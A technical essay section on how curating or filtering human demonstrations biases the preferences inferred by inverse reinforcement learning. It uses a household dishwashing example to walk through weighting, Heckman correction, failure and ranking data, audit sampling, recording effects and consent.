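If the curator keeps 30% of the quick clips but remembers it as 25%, the 60 clips count as 240. The learner then puts quick washing 0.18 ahead, so the correction has reversed the sign of the gap, although the result is still much closer to the truth than 1.10. Misremembering by five points causes a much larger error at low rates. If a curator keeps 6% of the quick clips but remembers it as 1%, the error is ln 6, or 1.79.

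Low rates also make the answer depend on a few clips. At 1%, the curator keeps an average of two of the 200 quick washes, and each counts 100 times. There is a 13% chance that none survives and a 9% chance that exactly four do, which would count as 400. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that weighting errors can become very large when selection is strong. *Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning* (2022) stabilizes the weights by raising probabilities below 0.05 to 0.05, so that no example counts more than 20 times. This brings back some of the bias, because treating 1% as 5% leaves the estimate for quick washing 1.61 too low.

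Weighting corrects for selection by letting each kept demonstration also represent similar ones that were left out. In an example from *Contextualizing selection bias in Mendelian randomization* (2018), someone with a 20% chance of entering a study also represents four similar people who didn't enter. Weighting can't correct for a kind of demonstration that the curator never keeps, such as a quick wash, because no kept demonstration can represent it.

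### When the survivors differ from the rest

The kept clips also have to resemble the clips they represent. Suppose the family leaves the tap running in 100 of the quick washes and turns it off in the other 100. The curator hates waste and keeps 10 of the first group and 50 of the second. The overall rate is still 30%, so the weights restore the total of 200 quick washes, but the tap is off in about 167 of them. The learner infers a preference of ln 5, or 1.61, for turning it off, although the family doesn't care. Separate weights for the two groups would fix this, but only if somebody had noticed that the tap affected which clips were kept.

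*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) measured a similar problem in tests of whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers. The score was 50.7% over all problems but about 58% over those the model answered correctly, which such tests often keep. Weighting by the number of reasoning steps the researchers could alter removed only 23% of the gap, or 34% with a separate rate for each number of steps. Problems with the same number of steps evidently still differed in ways that affected the score.

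Weighting the training data can make a model's intervals less reliable, even when the weights are exactly right for the visible features. Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, simulated data in which a hidden factor affected both the outcome and the chance of entering the training set. Where selection was strict, a standard model's 90% intervals contained only 64.4% of new outcomes. With exact weights, the figure fell to 43.1%. The weights gave the most influence to the selected cases that had been least likely to be selected given their visible features, and these cases had the most unusual hidden advantages.

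### Telling reward and retention apart

Another option is to put retention into the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the kept clips. If s is known, the learner can search for the R that makes those clips most probable. It would be convenient to estimate s from the same clips, but their proportions depend only on the product of s(τ) and exp(R(τ)/λ). Doubling one and halving the other changes nothing. Each of these families would leave 180 careful clips and 60 quick ones:

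| Recorded washes (careful, quick) | Share kept (careful, quick) | True gap in favour of careful washing |
|---|---|---|
| 200, 200 | 90%, 30% | 0 |
| 300, 100 | 60%, 60% | 1.10 |
| 200, 600 | 90%, 10% | −1.10 |

All three explanations fit the kept clips equally well, so no test on those clips can distinguish between them. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*. For any model in which the missing values themselves influence what goes missing, there is another in which only the observed data influence it. The second model fits the observed data exactly as well but makes different predictions about the missing values.

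Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found a similar problem with human irrationality. They show that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner, which is their term for whatever turns a person's wishes into actions. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this, because a person who wants something and pursues it sensibly acts just like one who wants the opposite and plans backwards, and the second explanation is hardly more complicated.

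A learner that chose the simplest explanation would also be misled about the dishes. The simplest explanation in the table has one retention rate for all clips, which gives the uncorrected 1.10 again. But retention is easier to find out than rationality, because a curator can record what they discard.

Even the total number of recordings helps. If the family knows it recorded 400 washes, it can work out that 160 are missing. The true gap would be ln(340/60), or 1.73, if all the missing washes were careful, and ln(180/220), or −0.20, if all were quick. This range is wide, but it rules out the third family.

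### Heckman's two-step method

Economists face the same difficulty with wages, which they observe only for people who have jobs. *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1979) proposed a correction and applied it to women's labour supply. The method needs some information about the missing cases, but not their outcomes.

Suppose a learner needs the average scrubbing time in quick washes. A log lists every quick wash, but videos exist only of the kept ones. The method assumes that the curator keeps a clip when its visible features and its hidden appeal together pass a threshold, and that hidden appeal follows a normal distribution. It then takes two steps:

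1. Use the log to estimate each wash's retention probability s. The average hidden appeal of the survivors is then m = φ(z)/s, where z is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability s, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z.
2. In the kept clips, fit scrubbing time to the visible features and m together. Setting m to zero then gives the average for all washes, including the discarded ones.

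For example, suppose software randomly assigns 100 quick washes to each of two curators. The strict one keeps 10, averaging 30 seconds of scrubbing, and the lenient one keeps 50, averaging 25 seconds. m is about 1.75 for the strict curator and 0.80 for the lenient one, so average scrubbing time rises by 5.2 seconds per unit of m. Extrapolating to m = 0 gives a true average of 20.8 seconds, compared with a plain average of 25.8 seconds for the 60 kept clips. An IRL method that matches average features could use the corrected figure as its target.

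This works because the choice of curator affects whether a clip survives but not how the person washed. Heckman's method needs an outside variable like this. With a single curator, all quick washes with the same visible features have the same m, so we can't separate the curator's taste from the family's habits. More detailed features would make m vary, but the answer would then depend heavily on the assumed normal curve.

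In Howe's simulations, the two-step method raised the 43.1% to 88.9% when it had an outside variable. Without one, it reached only 40.3% and its estimates were badly biased. The simulated data also met the method's assumptions, which real data may not. In *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique* (2000), Puhani recommends checking whether m mostly repeats the other features before choosing an estimator. *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model* (2023) cites a simulation in which ordinary regression on the biased data beat Heckman-based methods that had no valid outside variable.

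Howe suggests the annotator, site or batch as possible outside variables. The annotator qualifies only if who reviews a clip is unrelated to its content. If one annotator reviews all the evening clips, when people wash quickly, the method will attribute the effect of the time of day to that annotator's strictness.

### Learning from failed attempts

Where the discarded clips still exist, a learner can use them directly. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, developed an IRL method that takes both successful and failed demonstrations. Its reward is a weighted sum of features, such as closeness to a person, and each feature has one weight from the successes and another from the failures. The method repeats four steps:

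1. Train a policy on the sum of the two sets of weights.
2. Adjust the success weights so that the policy's average features move towards those of the successful demonstrations.
3. Set the failure weight of each feature to (the policy's average − the average in the failed demonstrations) / c.
4. Lower c a little, down to a fixed minimum.

If the failed runs contain more collisions than the current policy produces, collisions get a negative weight, and the next policy avoids them more. Because c starts large, the failures have little influence at first, which keeps learning stable.

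In a simulated navigation task, learning from both successful and failed demonstrations scored higher on the true reward than ordinary maximum-entropy IRL in all three scenarios, including one in which the failed runs also headed for the target. In another scenario, it still scored higher with successful demonstrations from 2,000 starting positions and failed ones from only five.

The researchers also used recordings of an expert steering a real telepresence robot around a person. For safety, they collected the 59 failures in a simulator, by deliberately driving the robot into people, following them or stopping next to them. Because these failures were performed, they show what someone thought rude driving looked like, which may differ from how people fail when trying to succeed.

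Learning from failures can help a robot learn what to avoid, but it doesn't undo a success filter's effect on inferred preferences. Suppose people try a hard method and an easy one 100 times each, and succeed in 40 hard attempts and 80 easy ones. A learner that matches the successes scores the hard method ln 2, or about 0.69, below the easy one. Treating the 60 hard failures and 20 easy ones as behavior to avoid gives it no reason to raise the hard method's score. To recover the even split, the learner has to treat failures as evidence of what people chose to attempt, and count all 200 attempts.

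Most later methods still treat failures as behavior to avoid. *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification* (Wu and Cao, 2025) rewards a system for behaving differently from its failed runs. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) trains a policy to match expert demonstrations while avoiding undesirable ones.

The amount of failure data has also grown. *RoboFailAtlas* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected 85,969 failed and 38,385 successful robot runs in simulation. It labelled a subset with what went wrong, which conditions remained unmet and whether the robot recovered. Adding penalties for predicted failures to a learned reward raised average success on five tasks to 50.6%, compared with 40.8% for the simulator's success signal. But the runs were a robot's own attempts, so they contain no evidence of what a person was trying to do.

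In research on chatbots, *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) uses "failure" differently, to mean a pair of answers that the reward model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. Its method trains the reward model to distinguish the answers in those pairs more clearly. Chatbots retrained with the resulting rewards produced less toxic text than those retrained with standard IRL rewards. For other kinds of preference, the method could backfire, because a near tie may mean that people like both answers about equally.

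### Learning from rankings

Rankings largely avoid the retention problem, because they don't depend on how often each behaviour appears. If the curator discards two thirds of the quick washes, the remaining ones still rank where they did before. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) presents a method called T-REX, which starts with demonstrations ranked from worst to best. A neural network scores each moment of a demonstration and adds up the scores. Training compares these totals in pairs, using the same formula as chatbot reward models, and raises the total of the higher-ranked demonstration relative to the other. A second system then learns by trial and error to get a high score from the network.

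Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, with 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained game-playing agents. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games. In Breakout it averaged 221 points, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. In Hero it scored zero, although the best demonstration scored 13,235. In Pong the learned reward favoured long games that neither side won clearly. With demonstrations from novice human players, T-REX beat the best player in three of five games.

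*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) found that irrelevant features and noisy preferences can each make a learned reward wrong. A system that maximises such a reward may score well on it but poorly on the true reward.

A ranking also reflects the ranker's values. When Brown and colleagues asked crowdworkers which of two recordings showed better play, their combined rankings agreed with the game scores on 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the demonstrations in five of the eight games. Dishwashing, however, has no score to check rankings against. If the household curator ranks every careful wash above every quick one, training can always improve the fit by widening the gap between their inferred rewards, and the result may be further from the truth than the estimate of 1.10 from filtering.

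Brown and colleagues dropped any pair on which the crowdworkers' most common answer was "Not Sure" or their votes tied. That makes sense when one player scored more, but with the dishes it would remove the evidence that the family doesn't mind either way. The researchers also tried ranking demonstrations by date, on the assumption that a learner improves, and this worked fairly well for simulated walking robots. But if the family gradually lost interest in scrubbing, ranking by date would put their demonstrations in the wrong order.

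Newer reward models can be trained on comparisons generated automatically. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained one on more than a million trajectories, using rules such as ranking an expert demonstration above a failed attempt at the same task. Their model ranked trajectories better than earlier reward models did.

The rules for measuring progress still contain judgements about what matters. Robometer scores an expert demonstration as progressing at a constant rate, so a pause to check a plate would count as progress. Zhao and colleagues count completed steps instead, so the same pause would add nothing to the score. Neither team asked demonstrators whether they wanted such pauses.

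*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* relies on someone stating how far each demonstrator's behaviour may fall short of the best possible, rather than on rankings. The learner keeps every reward function that fits all of these limits, so adding demonstrators can shrink this set but never enlarge it. The paper constructs cases in which this method's error can be made arbitrarily small, while ranking-based and maximum-entropy methods keep a fixed error.

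This approach works fairly well on the filtered dishes. Suppose someone declares that the family falls at most 0.1 points short of its best choice on average. In the kept clips, three quarters of the washes are careful and one quarter are quick. If careful washing were better by d, the family would fall d/4 short on average, so d can be at most 0.4. If quick washing were better by d, the family would fall 3d/4 short, so d can be at most 0.13. The selection makes the range lopsided, but the range still includes the true gap of zero. But a limit that is too strict can exclude the truth, and setting the limit requires some knowledge of what the family wants.

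### Sampling and documenting the rejects

It is much easier to measure selection while it happens than to reconstruct it later. The family could keep a random audit sample of the clips that the curator rejects. Suppose it keeps 40 of the 160 rejected clips and finds 35 quick washes and five careful ones. Each counts four times, so the estimated totals are

180 + 4 × 5 = 200 careful washes

60 + 4 × 35 = 200 quick washes

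With a random sample of only 40 clips, the inferred gap has a margin of error of about ±0.14, far narrower than the range of −0.20 to 1.73 from the total alone. The sample also solves the problem of the running tap, because it includes clips that the curator rejected for reasons nobody noticed. *Affordable Uplift* (2019) makes the same point about experiments on customers, where researchers who set the probabilities themselves don't have to estimate them.

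The robot can learn to wash from the selected clips while a separate system uses the full sample to infer what the family wants, so the audit clips needn't go into the robot's training set.

A log of every rejection takes less storage and preserves at least the frequencies, even for behaviour that the curator never keeps. *Nonignorable missing data*, a statistics textbook section, shows the calculation using blood pressure. If 87.8% of readings are present, and a pressure of 100 accounts for 1.5% of the present readings and 5.8% of the missing ones, then 65% of the readings of 100 are present. A curator with a log can calculate the retention rate for each kind of behaviour in the same way.

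The reason for each rejection matters because it may show that the selection rule is connected to the behaviour, as with the badly lit evening clips. Curators may give a convenient reason instead of the real one, so a second person should review some of the rejects without seeing the curator's reason.

Researchers often publish a datasheet, a document that describes who collected a dataset, how and for what purpose. A statement such as "we removed low-quality clips" gives a later user nothing to calculate with. These entries would be more useful:

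| Entry | Dishwashing example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts started and saved | 420 started, 400 saved | Limits the possible effect of survivorship |
| Clips kept and rejected, by type | 180 of 200 careful, 60 of 200 quick | Gives the weights |
| Who reviewed each clip, and how clips were assigned | Two curators, at random | Provides an outside variable |
| Selection rules, with the dates of changes | No clips under a minute from 1 March | Allows separate rates for each period |
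| What demonstrators heard and earned | "This will train a robot", $5 per accepted clip | Shows which motives to test for |

The recording software should count the attempts itself. Someone who has just broken a glass is unlikely to stop and fill in a form.

### Measuring the effect of being recorded

Even if a learner knows exactly how likely each demonstration was to be kept, correcting for selection only recovers R + g, the demonstrator's reward plus the distortion from performing. The learner can also try to model demonstrators as people who know they are teaching, but in the coloured-tile experiment this didn't improve its inferences about real people, so measuring g directly is safer.

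One method is to randomise what demonstrators are told before they start, as in the two-session test for robot operators. This requires no deception if the engineers use the second set of recordings only for testing. But even with 250 independent washes of each kind, an estimate of 0.5 for the teaching motive would have a 95% range of roughly 0.14 to 0.86. The comparison also can't detect any effect of the camera itself, because the camera is present in both sessions.

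Giving people a week or two with the camera before the recordings count may make them less nervous. The engineers can then check whether the share of careful washes stops changing. A steady share doesn't prove that people are behaving normally again, though, because a performance can become a habit. The participants in the ultimatum game may have formed such a habit within a few minutes.

A better check is a record that people barely notice. Suppose a careful wash uses six litres of water and a quick one uses two. If the water meter shows an average of 4.49 litres per wash on filmed days and 4.00 on other days, the family washes carefully 62% of the time on camera and 50% of the time off it, which gives a g of 0.5. The filmed and unfilmed days have to be otherwise similar, since washing up after a greasy roast would also use more water. The plates in the rack are another record of unfilmed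 washing, because any dried egg left on them can be seen later.

### Consent to unobtrusive recording

Unobtrusive records are most informative, but also hardest to justify, when people have forgotten about them or never knew they existed. A hidden camera in a kitchen would capture guests and children as well as the person at the sink, and better data about dishwashing doesn't justify installing one. Secrecy may not work anyway. In the garment factories near Delhi, workers who hadn't been told what the head cameras were for guessed their purpose or took them off.

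The family could agree in advance to recordings at unannounced times. This respects their choice, but they may then behave as if the camera were always on. Letting them review and delete clips afterwards gives them more control but creates a new selection effect. If they delete 20% of the quick washes and 5% of the careful ones, the apparent preference for careful washing rises by ln(0.95/0.80), or 0.17. People who refuse to take part may also wash differently from those who agree.

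Recording less reduces these problems. A weekly total from the water meter is enough to estimate the share of careful washes, and it doesn't show who was in the kitchen or what they said. Collecting it still requires consent, because water use can reveal when a home is empty.

Audit samples raise a similar issue because they preserve clips that somebody wanted to discard. If the family has agreed, the sample can include a clip that a curator rejects for poor lighting. But when a family member deletes a clip, the system should erase the video and keep at most a count. This reduces accuracy somewhat, but the engineers can report the number of deletions and calculate how much the missing clips could change the result.

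### Checking demonstrations against other evidence

Demonstrations become easier to interpret alongside what people say they prefer and how they correct the robot. A system can in principle combine all three with Bayes' rule:

P(R | all evidence) ∝ P(R) · P(clips | R) · P(answers | R) · P(corrections | R)

This treats the sources as independent once R is known, and it needs a model of how each one can mislead. Without such models, the largest source dominates the estimate. In the earlier example with both selection and a camera motive, the curator kept 560 careful clips and 113 quick ones, a gap of 1.60. Suppose the family also answers 20 questions about which kind of wash the robot should copy, choosing each kind 10 times. Counting these answers as 20 more washes lowers the gap only to 1.53.

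Comparing the sources before combining them is more useful. If the clips were representative and the answers followed the same preferences, about 17 of the 20 answers should favour careful washing, and the chance of 10 or fewer doing so would be below one in a thousand. The disagreement gives the engineers good reason to look at the rejected clips, although they can't tell from it which source is wrong.

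People can also perform when they answer questions, because they may not want to tell an engineer that they prefer to give plates a quick wipe. Corrections are closer to ordinary behaviour. If the robot scrubs every plate and someone keeps taking the sponge away, that is evidence of a preference that the filtered clips hid. But people only correct what they see the robot do, and they let small annoyances pass when stepping in is a nuisance.

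Questions are more informative when they ask people to give something up. If each minute of waiting subtracts 0.1 points, the engineers could ask whether the family would wait five more minutes for a careful wash. If the family sincerely answers no, the gap must be below 0.5, which is incompatible with the 1.60 inferred from the clips.
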